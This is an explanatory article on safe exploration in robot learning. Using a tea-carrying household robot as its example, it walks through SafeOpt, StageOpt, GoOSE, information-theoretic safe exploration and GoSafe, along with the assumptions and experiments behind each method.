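# How a robot can learn what is dangerous without causing the danger

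## Why learning from failures requires failures

A robot that learns by trying things may try something harmful. Safe exploration is the part of robot learning that deals with this problem. Engineers can program many limits into a robot before it leaves the factory, but the robot has to find others on site because they depend on the building, the load and the people nearby. Work on the problem draws on control engineering, statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions.

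A robot carrying a full mug of hot tea from the kitchen to the sofa may have to pass people on the way. The tea gets cold if the robot moves too slowly and spills, possibly onto a child, if it moves too fast. The fastest safe speed is somewhere in between, but nobody can look it up because it depends on the mug, the floor and the robot's wheels. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog, and requires that the robot not spill the drink onto anyone.

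The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its movements. A few adjustable numbers often set the policy, and for the mug the most important is speed. A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold throughout a run. Here, the constraint is that no liquid leaves the mug. This is stricter than the requirement of Tsai and colleagues, because spilling tea on an empty floor violates it, but the robot can check it without working out where everybody is standing.

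The *safety margin* measures how far a run stayed from breaking the constraint. Here it is the smallest gap between the tea and the rim during the run. If the margin is below zero, tea went over the rim and the run is a *violation*, also called a failure. Any other run is safe. A *near-miss* is a run without a violation in which the margin fell below a warning level fixed beforehand, or in which a person or an automatic fallback had to step in. The *safe set* contains the settings that can be certified as safe from the robot's current data and assumptions. It may leave out harmless settings, and if an assumption is wrong it may include unsafe ones. Learning starts from an *initial safe set*, the speeds that someone already knows to be safe, such as a crawl.

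The margin is worth measuring because a dry floor shows only that no tea spilled. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that one observes whether a catastrophe happened, never how probable it was, although close calls are sometimes detectable. A reading in the middle of a run can also mislead. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) call a state "unviable" when nothing has failed yet but failure has become unavoidable. A robot moving too fast to stop without spilling the tea is in such a state even while the tea is still in the mug.

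### Two homes with the same record

Suppose the robot has carried the mug many times at every speed up to some limit without a spill, and we want to know whether the next speed up is safe. Imagine two homes, one with level floors and one with a loose floorboard in the hallway. The board gives gently under slow wheels but kicks under faster ones. It has made no difference at the speeds tried so far, so the robot's records from the two homes are identical. At the next speed, nothing spills in the level home, but in the other the tea spills on anyone standing in the hallway.

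The robot's decision can depend only on its records, which are the same in both homes, so it makes the same decision in both. If it speeds up, it scalds someone in the home with the loose board. If it refuses, nobody gets hurt, but in the level home it stays slow forever and never learns that the faster speed was safe. Tossing a coin does not help, because the chance of speeding up is still the same in both homes. More practice at the old speeds does not help either, because the new records would also match.

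This proves that a record of safe runs cannot distinguish the two homes, so the information that does must come from elsewhere. It does not prove that every robot must eventually scald someone. The tea would often give some warning by climbing a little higher with each increase in speed. But the robot can rely on that warning only if the margin changes gradually with speed, and nothing in its records rules out loose boards.

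Learning theory has a starker version of this argument, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever, and it has no way to tell in advance which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to explain why guarantees need assumptions.

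*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for physical systems. It defines a starting state as safe only if the system stays within bounds under every law of motion that fits both the prior knowledge and the data so far. With no prior knowledge, no starting state is safe, because from any of them some possible law of motion quickly takes the system out of bounds. A little prior knowledge can make safe learning possible. Suppose the system is linear, four numbers describe its state, and its unknown coefficients lie within known limits. The paper's algorithm then either recovers the exact law of motion from at most four one-step trials, all of them safe, or certifies that safe learning is impossible.

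Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, found that when robots infer their limits from people's safe demonstrations, they typically forbid everything the expert did not happen to do. One example in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) began with 2^25 possible unsafe regions, which is the number for 25 cells that may each be safe or unsafe. After four safe demonstrations, 256 possibilities (2^8) remained, because no demonstration had entered eight of the cells and the safe data gave no information about them. Adding generated examples of unsafe paths reduced the 256 possibilities to 3.

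Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, let a language model write and revise control programs for real robots through repeated attempts, some of which ended in collisions. One robot turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. From then on, the program checked every base movement against the area the base would sweep. A robot arm in an unusual posture drove its elbow into a camera. Afterwards the system kept to ordinary postures, and it later declined to pick up a banana because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of that camera.

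These rules are sensible. The robot learned the one about the cabinet from a collision, although a programmer could have written it beforehand. If the nearest object had been a toddler, the robot would have learned the same rule by hitting, and possibly injuring, the child.

### What a method can add

Every method therefore adds something to the record of safe runs. It can assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in speed changes the margin by only a limited amount (the upper limit on that rate of change is the *Lipschitz constant*). SafeOpt uses this assumption to certify new settings from their neighbours. A method can also provide a *backup policy*, such as braking gently with the mug held level, that is known to return the robot to safety from the states that trigger it. It can allow failures up to a *failure budget*, the number of violations after which exploration must stop. Or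 it can use information from outside the robot's own trials, such as a resident's warning that the board in the hallway is loose.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the theoretical literature along similar lines, into work that assumes every error is recoverable, work that supplies prior knowledge and work that allows outside help. In practice these approaches overlap. For example, their own agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, but it also needs a smoothness assumption that advice for one situation remains roughly right in similar ones.

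Outside information could include accidents that other robots have already had, but few people have kept records of them. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, most datasets are heavily skewed towards successful demonstrations, and their makers often discard failed and nearly failed attempts. Collecting new failures is also hard. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the failures that matter for safety as rare, costly or unsafe to gather on hardware, and recommends simulation as a complement.

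### Trial and error outside the simulator

The two-homes argument is much weaker in a simulator, because simulated tea can't burn anyone. In one task from Huang and colleagues, a simulated humanoid steps over a bar, and its program uses only foot placements identified as safe through earlier falls. Each fall used computing time and required a restart.

Tsai and colleagues observe that the physical world has no simple reset. A burn remains after the run ends, and if someone cancels the errand halfway, the robot is still holding the tea and has to put it down safely before it does anything else.

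Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the usual trial-and-error learning algorithms work only under the assumption that catastrophe is impossible, either because no action has irreversible effects or because the learner is reset at the start of each episode. Under some definitions of success, an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as behaving optimally, because it can do no better from there.

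In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They proved that, assuming the world does not offer near-perfect reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or enter a state from which it can no longer even reach destruction. For a capable machine, the second outcome means a severe loss of ability. A tea-carrying robot does not need such a broad guarantee, so the theorem does not show that it will meet either fate. But the theorem does count against the hope that enough exploration will eventually make exploration safe.

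A robot that learns from failures in a home can also endanger bystanders. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements, lists children, elderly users, pets, hot surfaces and changing furniture layouts among the things that set homes apart from laboratories. A researcher who tests a robot arm chose the trial, expects the arm to do something odd now and then, and can keep a hand near the stop button. A toddler in the hallway hasn't agreed to the trial, and a visitor may not even know that the robot is trying a new speed that day. Some failures would reach these people even without exploration, because robots also fail for other reasons. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists software crashes and hardware degradation among the causes. But exploration adds a risk that somebody decided to take on the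 residents' behalf.

Heim and colleagues note that failures on hardware risk damage, take time to reset and often give little indication of which way to improve. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for experiments that return no measurement once the robot has crashed, and reserves it for failures that are undesired but not catastrophic. For example, a puddle on the floor shows that the robot's speed was too high, but there may be no usable measurement of by how much.

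### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimization

The robot can make only a few runs, so it has to learn a lot from each one. The usual statistical tool for this is the *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts an unknown function and gives an uncertainty for every prediction. For the mug, the function gives the safety margin at each speed. The robot has noisy measurements at a few speeds and needs to estimate the margin at the rest.

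One can picture a Gaussian process as a very large collection of candidate curves, each of which assigns a margin to every speed. Before the first run, curves that vary at a plausible rate have the most weight. A formula called the kernel defines "plausible" by setting how closely the margins at two speeds should agree, given how far apart the speeds are. Each run then takes weight away from the curves that miss the measured value. The posterior mean, μ(x), is the weighted average of the curves at speed x and serves as the best estimate of the margin there. The posterior standard deviation, σ(x), is their spread. ("Posterior" means "after taking the data into account".) σ(x) is small near speeds that the robot has tried, where the curves lie close together, and grows further away as they spread out.

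A cautious method subtracts a few multiples of σ(x) from μ(x) and accepts the speed only if this pessimistic estimate of the margin is at least zero. The number of multiples depends on the *confidence parameter*, delta, which is the permitted probability of at least one violation during the whole course of learning, if the method's assumptions hold.

The two-homes argument still holds. With the same kernel, identical records give identical values of μ(x) and σ(x) in both homes. The kernel favours the level home because, before any data arrive, it makes a sudden collapse in the margin between neighbouring speeds improbable. That is a good guess for most floors, but in the home with the loose board, the pessimistic estimate can stay well above zero at the speed at which the tea spills.

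*Bayesian optimization* uses such a model to choose the next trial. The robot makes a few initial runs and fits the Gaussian process to the results. A scoring rule, the acquisition function, then gives each possible setting credit for good predicted performance and for high uncertainty. The robot runs the setting with the best score, adds the result to its data and repeats. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cart that balances a pole, with one number to tune and trials of 30 seconds. After three random trials, the model needed about ten more to predict the best value accurately, despite noisy measurements. The method suits problems with few adjustable numbers, typically fewer than ten. For these, it may need only tens of trials, while deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural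 networks, typically takes millions.

Nothing in the basic loop prevents harm. The loop may even favor harmful settings, because uncertainty raises a setting's score and the most uncertain speeds for the mug are the fast ones that nobody has dared to try. A safer version needs two models, one to predict the delivery time and one to predict the margin, and a decision about when the constraint applies. Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained Bayesian optimization, which allows violations during the search and requires only the final setting to be acceptable, from safe Bayesian optimization, which requires every trial to be acceptable. A failure budget falls between the two. With the constrained version, the robot could scald someone while searching for a safe speed for the tea.

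## Testing only what is already certified safe

The strictest way to keep a learning robot from scalding anyone is to allow only speeds that its data already certify as safe. The robot can still get faster, but it must first use data from slower runs to show that a higher speed is safe.

The rule protects people in the hallway on every run, including runs meant only to gather information. Without it, a robot that will be safe by its fiftieth run may hurt someone standing there during the eleventh. The rule also limits what the robot can learn less than one might expect. A run that leaves 4 mm between the tea and the rim can teach the robot as much as a spill. If the margin shrinks gradually, the robot can learn where the danger begins by tracking the gap as it narrows.

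In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into SafeOpt, an algorithm with a proof. They intended it for medicine as well as robotics. A physician looking for a better therapy can start from treatments similar to those known to be safe, and each good result makes a few more treatments safe to consider.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

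SafeOpt needs a finite list of candidate settings, an initial safe set S₀, a Gaussian process kernel, a Lipschitz constant L and a safety threshold. In the original algorithm, the function to maximize is also the one that must never fall below the threshold. This suits a patient whose muscles should respond as strongly as possible and never too weakly.

The mug example needs two functions. The safety margin g(x) is the margin in millimetres at speed x, and the performance f(x) could be the temperature of the tea when it reaches the sofa. The formulas below keep the two functions separate. Replacing g with f, and zero with the threshold, gives the original algorithm.

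Each round begins with confidence bounds. For every speed on the list, the Gaussian process supplies the interval

μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x),

where t numbers the coming trial and √βₜ is the number of standard deviations of caution. SafeOpt keeps only the part of this interval that also lies inside all the earlier ones, so the bounds can tighten but never loosen. The lower end is lₜ(x), the upper end is uₜ(x), and the width wₜ(x) is the distance between them.

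Then the safe set grows. A new speed x′ joins if some speed x already in the set has a lower bound large enough to absorb the worst drop that the Lipschitz constant allows between the two:

Sₜ = { x′ : lₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x in Sₜ₋₁ }.

SafeOpt runs only speeds in this set, but most of them are not worth a trial. One reason to try a speed is that it might be the best. The *potential maximizers* are the certified speeds whose optimistic performance is at least as good as the best pessimistic performance in the set:

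Mₜ = { x in Sₜ : uₜᶠ(x) ≥ the largest lₜᶠ(x′) among all x′ in Sₜ },

where the superscript marks bounds on f. If tea carried at 0.2 m/s arrives at 58 °C or more, and tea carried at 0.1 m/s arrives at 56 °C at best, the slower speed drops out.

The other reason to try a speed is that the result might certify new ones. The *potential expanders* are the certified speeds at which a good enough measurement would enlarge the safe set:

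Gₜ = { x in Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0 for at least one x′ outside Sₜ }.

This is the certification rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one. SafeOpt uses this optimistic bound only to choose which certified speed to test, not to certify any speed.

Finally, SafeOpt runs the most uncertain candidate, the x in Mₜ or Gₜ with the largest wₜ(x). It adds the measurement to the data and starts again. The search can stop once no candidate's interval is wider than a chosen precision ε.

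Testing the expanders helps the search find better settings. Sui and colleagues compared their method with a simpler rule that always runs the certified setting with the highest optimistic score. They drew 100 random functions on a grid of 50 by 50 settings, started from 100 different safe points on each and allowed 100 trials per start. Both methods very rarely fell below the threshold, but the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

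### The mug in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the smallest gap between the tea and the rim changes by at most 50 mm for each metre per second of extra speed, so L is 50. The robot starts at 0.2 m/s, and after a few runs the lower bound on the gap at that speed is 20 mm. In the worst case, the gap closes when the speed rises by another 20/50 = 0.4 m/s, so every speed up to 0.6 m/s is certified.

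| Speed tried (m/s) | Worst case before the trial (mm) | Lower bound after the trial (mm) | Certified up to (m/s) | Newly certified range (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | – | 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

Before the trial at 0.5 m/s, the robot could count on only 5 mm there, because the extra 0.3 m/s might have used up 15 of the 20 mm. The trial raises the lower bound to 12 mm. Dividing the 7 mm gain by 50 extends the certified range by 0.14 m/s. The trial at 0.7 m/s gains only 2 mm, which extends the range by 0.04 m/s. The steps shrink because the tea is now rising almost as fast as the worst case allows, and a robot that gains almost nothing from a trial is close to the limit. The lower bound fell by 8 mm between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s, and at that rate it would reach zero at 0.8 m/s. The robot now has a good estimate of the speed at which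 spilling starts, and it has not spilled any tea.

The same numbers show how the expander rule works. After the first step, suppose that the upper bound at 0.5 m/s is 22 mm. A measurement that good would certify speeds up to 0.94 m/s, so 0.5 is an expander. At 0.1 m/s, even an upper bound of 24 mm reaches only 0.58 m/s, which the robot has already certified, so another crawl would be a waste of tea. (SafeOpt would probably have picked a speed nearer 0.6 than 0.5, since uncertainty grows with distance from earlier trials. The example uses 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.)

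The choice of candidate speeds also matters. If the list contained only multiples of 0.1 m/s, the robot would stop at 0.7, because its last trial certifies 0.78 but not 0.8. All the certificates depend on the figure of 50 being correct. If a loose floorboard shrinks the gap by 30 mm from one speed to the next, they no longer guarantee safety.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for SafeOpt has four conditions. The function never changes faster than L. A known number B limits how complicated it is, as measured by the chosen kernel. The noise in the measurements averages zero and has a known limit. The initial settings really are safe. If all four hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ both of the following are true:

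- No setting that SafeOpt tries, from the first trial to the last, violates the constraint.
- After a finite number of trials, the setting with the best lower bound on performance is within ε of the best setting *reachable* from the initial safe set.

The δ applies to one home, not to a fleet of robots in many homes.

"Reachable" has an exact meaning. Suppose the robot could learn the margin everywhere in a set S to within ε. It could then certify

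R(S) = S ∪ { x : g(x′) − ε − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x′ in S }.

Repeating this step from S₀ until it adds nothing new gives the reachable set. With a precision of 1 mm, the mug robot can certify speeds only up to the one that leaves a 1 mm gap, because subtracting the 1 mm error leaves no margin for certifying a faster speed. If the tea spills at some range of speeds but stays in the mug at higher ones, those higher speeds remain outside the reachable set.

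So the guarantee covers only the best reachable setting, which may be much worse than the best overall. But Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that learns the function only to within ε can certify anything outside the reachable set. This is probably the strongest point in favour of SafeOpt, because any other method with the same assumptions and precision would have to test an uncertified setting to go further.

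The proof relies on the fact that repeated trials shrink the intervals. While the safe set stays the same, the widest interval among the candidates keeps getting narrower. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or SafeOpt has already certified everything that is reachable at that precision. The same reasoning for the maximizers shows that the best certified setting is nearly optimal. The number of trials is at most the smallest t* for which

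t* / (β_t* · γ_t*) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε²,

where N is the number of reachable settings when the precision is perfect, C depends on the noise, and γ_t measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large, so the last millimetre of precision is expensive.

The caution required by the proof limits the robot even more. The safety margin is √βₜ standard deviations, where βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ). With B and γₜ both equal to 1 and δ at 5%, the margin is about 90 standard deviations on the first trial. A robot that cautious would hardly leave its initial safe set. Later work uses a tighter formula for the margin, B + σ√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ))), where σ now describes the noise. With the same values and σ equal to 1, this gives about 4 standard deviations. Experimenters usually pick 2 or 3 instead of using a formula.

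The theorem applies to the underlying value g(x), but each trial returns that value plus noise. If the noise comes from the camera that reads the gap, a certified run keeps the tea in the mug. If it comes from the tea, which sloshes a little differently every time, a speed with an average margin of 1 mm counts as safe in the theorem but still spills now and then. The theorem already assumes a limit on the noise, so the robot can avoid these spills by certifying a speed only if its margin is at least as large as that limit, rather than at least zero.

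### From recordings to a flying robot

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on data, without a robot. One data set covered 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, delivered through implanted electrodes in 126 different configurations, each described by four numbers. The aim was to find configurations that make the lower-limb muscles respond strongly. Poor configurations hinder rehabilitation and are often painful, so any response below a threshold counted as unsafe.

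Over 300 trials, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer soon chose configurations below the threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely, and the configurations it sampled had a clearly higher average response. In a second test, on 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films, SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. Its safety guarantee assumes a smooth function, and film ratings may not meet that assumption.

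Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, then gave what they describe as the first demonstration on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two numbers in the controller for position along one axis, while separate controllers handled heading and the other two directions. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and a score measured over five seconds penalized position errors, unwanted motion and control effort. The safety threshold applied to this score, because an unstable controller usually scores far worse than a stable one.

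The two numbers had 10,000 possible combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone. The search began with a stable but poor controller. In 30 experiments, totaling about two and a half minutes of measured flight, it found a controller with a fast, smooth response and never ran a setting below the threshold. Standard Bayesian optimization would have begun with an unstable controller, in the corner of the range where the model was least certain.

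The first few trials stayed close to the starting point while the model learned which nearby settings were safe. Later trials were spread out coarsely to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best setting. The threshold had to be lower than the starting controller's score, because if the two were equal, no neighbouring setting could have been certified.

Berkenkamp and colleagues changed one part of the algorithm because a Lipschitz constant is hard to choose in practice. They certified a setting whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound there was above the threshold. To find expanders, their program added an imaginary measurement at a setting's upper bound and counted how many new settings would then pass. This change moves the smoothness assumption from the Lipschitz constant into the kernel. They set the kernel so that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in either number could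 lead to a very different score, which is a cautious choice for a range only 0.7 wide.

They also used 2 standard deviations, so if the model is right, a setting exactly on the border of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials there would have a roughly even chance of at least one violation. The real risk was presumably much lower, since many trials lay well inside the border, but it was not the small δ of the theorem. The flights are good evidence that careful expansion works on a physical machine, but weaker evidence for any particular probability of a violation.

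### Several constraints and changing conditions

A single threshold on a performance score is too crude for a home, where the robot must keep the tea in the mug, keep its distance from people and stay within the limits of its motors. An extension called SafeOpt-MC gives each constraint its own Gaussian process and treats performance separately. The robot may try only settings that pass every constraint, so each added constraint can only shrink the safe set. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, cites the method's use on a flying robot, where the search could evaluate only control settings whose flight paths stayed within given limits.

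Conditions also change, for example when one guest wants a fuller mug than another. A contextual version of the method adds such a condition to the model as an extra input, which the robot observes but cannot choose. Runs with one filling level then help to predict the margin at another. Suppose the next mug holds tea 5 mm higher, and that this takes at most 5 mm off every gap in the invented example. The bound at 0.7 m/s falls from 4 mm to −1 mm, so the trial at that speed no longer certifies it. The bound at 0.5 m/s falls from 12 mm to 7 mm, which still certifies speeds up to 0.64 m/s. The robot has to slow down for the fuller mug, but it doesn't have to start again from a very low speed. Stenger and colleagues cite a contextual method for tuning the controllers that regulate room temperature.

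Data can also come from another machine. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied SafeOpt-MC to simulated mobile phone networks. In a real network, testing one antenna setting may take a day, and a bad setting cuts users off. Before tuning an antenna's tilt, their method finds the antenna that behaved most similarly when another parameter was tuned and copies ten of its data points into the new model. This made the early search more efficient than with SafeOpt-MC alone. In one example, the borrowed data gave the search three separate safe regions at the start, which a search from a single safe setting might never have connected.

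A robot could use data from another household in the same way, but its certificate would then depend on the assumption that the two homes are alike. Data from the home with level floors would be a poor guide for the robot in the home with the loose floorboard. Castell Blasco and Bouton acknowledge that a poorly correlated partner may reduce the benefit, but in a home it could also undermine the certificate.

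### Fewer trials under the same rule

Later algorithms keep the rule that every trial needs a certificate and change how the robot spends its trials.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which separates expanding the safe set from optimizing performance. The algorithm first runs only expanders, until the safe set stops growing or a fixed number of trials is over. It then optimizes performance within the set, typically by running the certified setting with the highest optimistic score. Part of the motivation is that SafeOpt picks the most uncertain candidate, so with two functions it has to compare uncertainties that may be in different units, such as millimetres and degrees. StageOpt avoids this comparison. Its first stage also doesn't need performance measurements, so a physician could begin by asking a patient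 only whether each stimulus is comfortable.

On random test functions with one or three constraints, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The same paper also tested a standard constrained optimizer, which controls the risk of each step separately rather than over the whole search. To hold the total risk to 10% over 100 trials, it could accept only a 0.1% risk per trial, which restricted its search so much that it missed the best setting.

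Experimenters also tested StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs, in 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode on the patient's spinal cord to try to restore grip. For each pattern, the experimenters exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. According to the paper, the algorithm never sampled an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials.

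This is the most impressive test of the certified-only rule described here, because a person was at risk. But it involved only one patient, and the method assumed that the patient's response to stimulation would not change over the ten weeks. It also took several hundred trials, and a household may not tolerate that many with cups of tea.

Turchetta and colleagues argue that SafeOpt and StageOpt waste many of these trials because they try to map the entire safe set. Suppose the mug robot tunes its cornering as well as its speed. Both algorithms may spend trials on very slow driving with very sharp turns because that combination lies on the border, even though nobody would want it. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025), a paper on tuning controllers that plan ahead, makes the same criticism of SafeOpt.

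Their alternative, GoOSE (for "goal-oriented safe exploration"), starts from an ordinary optimizer with no safety rule of its own. The optimizer suggests a setting that it would like to try. GoOSE compares the suggestion with two sets. The pessimistic set uses lower bounds, as SafeOpt does, and contains what the data certify. The optimistic set uses upper bounds,

{ x : uₜ(z) − L·|x − z| − ε ≥ 0 for some z in the pessimistic set },

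extended step by step in the same way, and contains everything that might still turn out to be certifiable.

If the suggestion is in the pessimistic set, the robot runs it. If it is only in the optimistic set, GoOSE runs certified settings that could help certify it, starting with those that matter most for this goal. It continues until the suggestion is either certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the optimizer has to suggest something else. In the worst case, GoOSE needs as many trials as a method that explores everything. Its theorem gives the same kind of guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all trials together.

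Turchetta and colleagues used terrain models of 16 places on Mars to simulate a rover that had to find a route without entering slopes steeper than it could handle. Across 64 scenarios, GoOSE needed on average 30% as many samples as an undirected safe explorer to find its first path, and a rival method needed 38%. While exploring, the rover drove 12.7% as much with GoOSE as with the undirected explorer, and 0.7% as much with the rival method. However, the rival method cannot guarantee that it will find a path when one exists.

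*Information-theoretic safe exploration* replaces the rule for choosing expanders. SafeOpt runs the most uncertain candidate, but a trial there may reveal little, for instance because measurements at that setting are very noisy. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, instead ask how much a trial would reveal about whether some other setting is safe. For each certified x and any other setting z, they compute the mutual information

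I(measurement at x ; whether g(z) ≥ 0),

which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the safety of z after a trial at x. The algorithm runs the x that achieves the largest value for any z. The value is small if the model is already nearly sure about z, or if a trial at x has little bearing on it.

This method needs no Lipschitz constant and no finite list of settings. On 100 random functions of two variables, it enlarged the safe set at least as efficiently as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants tested. A constant that was too high could leave StageOpt with no expanders, and one that was too low made it spend trials deep inside the safe set. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the two methods did about equally well. The experiments used 2 standard deviations, which Bottero and colleagues say gives safety for each trial but not for all trials jointly.

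Their first paper proved only that the method either keeps enlarging the safe set or eventually learns the margin throughout it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) added a search for the best setting and proved that the combined method can learn the value of the reachable optimum to any desired precision. This closes most of the gap to SafeOpt's theorem.

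### More parameters and newer tests

Bayesian optimization usually works with only a few adjustable numbers, and the limit is especially tight when every trial needs a certificate. The drone's two numbers had 100 levels each, and ten such numbers would give 10²⁰ combinations. That is too many to check, so the candidates have to be further apart. A small certified step may then fall short of the next candidate, as in the mug example with multiples of 0.1. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports that, for this reason, safe methods may struggle to expand the certified set at all beyond ten parameters. Bottero and colleagues reached ten on an artificial function by searching along one randomly chosen line at a time.

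Some newer work tries to make the assumptions easier to meet. SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt both require the user to know the complexity limit B for every constraint as well as a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) presents a way to tune vehicle controllers under several constraints without knowing B. The method still requires a Lipschitz constant, but an engineer can picture what "50 mm per metre per second" means, which is hard to do for B.

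*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tuned two parameters of a controller for a Franka robot arm. It started from a single safe setting, with δ at one in a thousand, and improved the arm's performance over 200 trials without any violations. The arm was simulated, however, so a violation would have hurt nobody. The drone's 30 experiments and the patient's 564 trials are still stronger evidence because they took place in the physical world.

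## Going further with a tested way back

SafeOpt chooses a speed, the robot drives to the sofa, and the algorithm learns only the result. A real robot can check the tea many times a second and slow down on the way. If it can always slow down before the tea reaches the rim, it can try a speed that earlier data haven't shown to be safe. It will either reach the sofa without a spill or break off the run before the tea spills.

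Driving instructors work on the same principle. A learner may try a roundabout for the first time because the instructor has a second brake pedal. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the learner will get through, as long as the instructor can stop the car in time.

For a robot, the second pedal is a backup policy. The argument for using one is that a spill can hurt people, but running at an uncertified speed does not by itself. Requiring a certificate for the whole run rules out many harmless trials, some of which may lead to much better settings.

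### A gap that SafeOpt cannot cross

Suppose the hallway has tiles 20 cm wide and the tea naturally sloshes four times a second. At 0.8 m/s, the wheels hit four joints a second, so every bump pushes the tea in time with its sloshing, and the tea spills after a few metres. At 1.1 m/s, the bumps come too fast to match the sloshing, and the tea stays fairly calm. The robot then has two safe ranges of speed with an unsafe range between them. The faster range is better because the tea arrives hotter.

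If SafeOpt starts from a crawl, the upper range lies outside its reachable set. To see why, take any certified speed x below the gap and any speed z inside it. The margin g never changes faster than the Lipschitz constant L allows, so

g(x) − L·|x − z| ≤ g(z) < 0.

If the model is right, the lower bound at x is never higher than g(x). The certificate from x therefore ends before z, and SafeOpt cannot reach the speeds beyond the gap either. More trials at x only bring the lower bound closer to g(x). With two or more adjustable numbers, SafeOpt can sometimes find a way around an unsafe region, but not if that region completely separates the safe regions.

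Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions occur, for example, in linear control systems, and that the quality of SafeOpt's result then depends heavily on where it starts. The method in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* has the same limit because it also tries only certified settings.

A method can also cross the gap without a backup by accepting some risk. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* allows settings in separate regions if the model predicts that each has at least a chosen probability of being safe on that trial. But the risks of single trials add up over a long search. GoSafe instead keeps SafeOpt's limit on the risk of the whole search and also uses what happens during the run, which SafeOpt ignores.

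### The three stages of GoSafe

The *state* is everything about the robot and its load that affects what happens next. For the mug, it includes the robot's speed and the height and motion of the tea. GoSafe certifies pairs of a policy a and a starting state x. A pair is safe if the margin stays at zero or above for the whole run when the robot starts in state x and follows policy a.

In the mug example, a policy is a target speed. If the robot is already rolling at 0.9 m/s, the policy "drive at 0.2 m/s" makes it brake gently, so an ordinary slow policy can serve as a backup. A new pair (a′, x′) joins the safe set if some certified pair (a, x) satisfies

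l(a, x) − Lₐ·|a − a′| − Lₓ·(|x − x′| + μ) ≥ 0,

where l is the lower bound on the margin. The constants Lₐ and Lₓ limit how fast the margin changes with the policy and with the state. GoSafe rounds states to a grid, and μ covers the rounding error.

GoSafe can get around the gap by using different starting states. Cruising at 0.8 m/s spills the tea because the bumps have time to build up the sloshing, but braking through 0.8 m/s may reduce the margin by only a few millimetres. GoSafe can therefore learn, in small certified steps, that braking works from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m/s, even though the robot could not safely cruise at every one of those speeds.

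Before each trial, GoSafe goes through three stages in order and uses the first one that still has something to offer:

1. *SafeOpt from the nominal start.* The robot always starts in the same state, such as standing in the kitchen with calm tea, and GoSafe works exactly as SafeOpt does.
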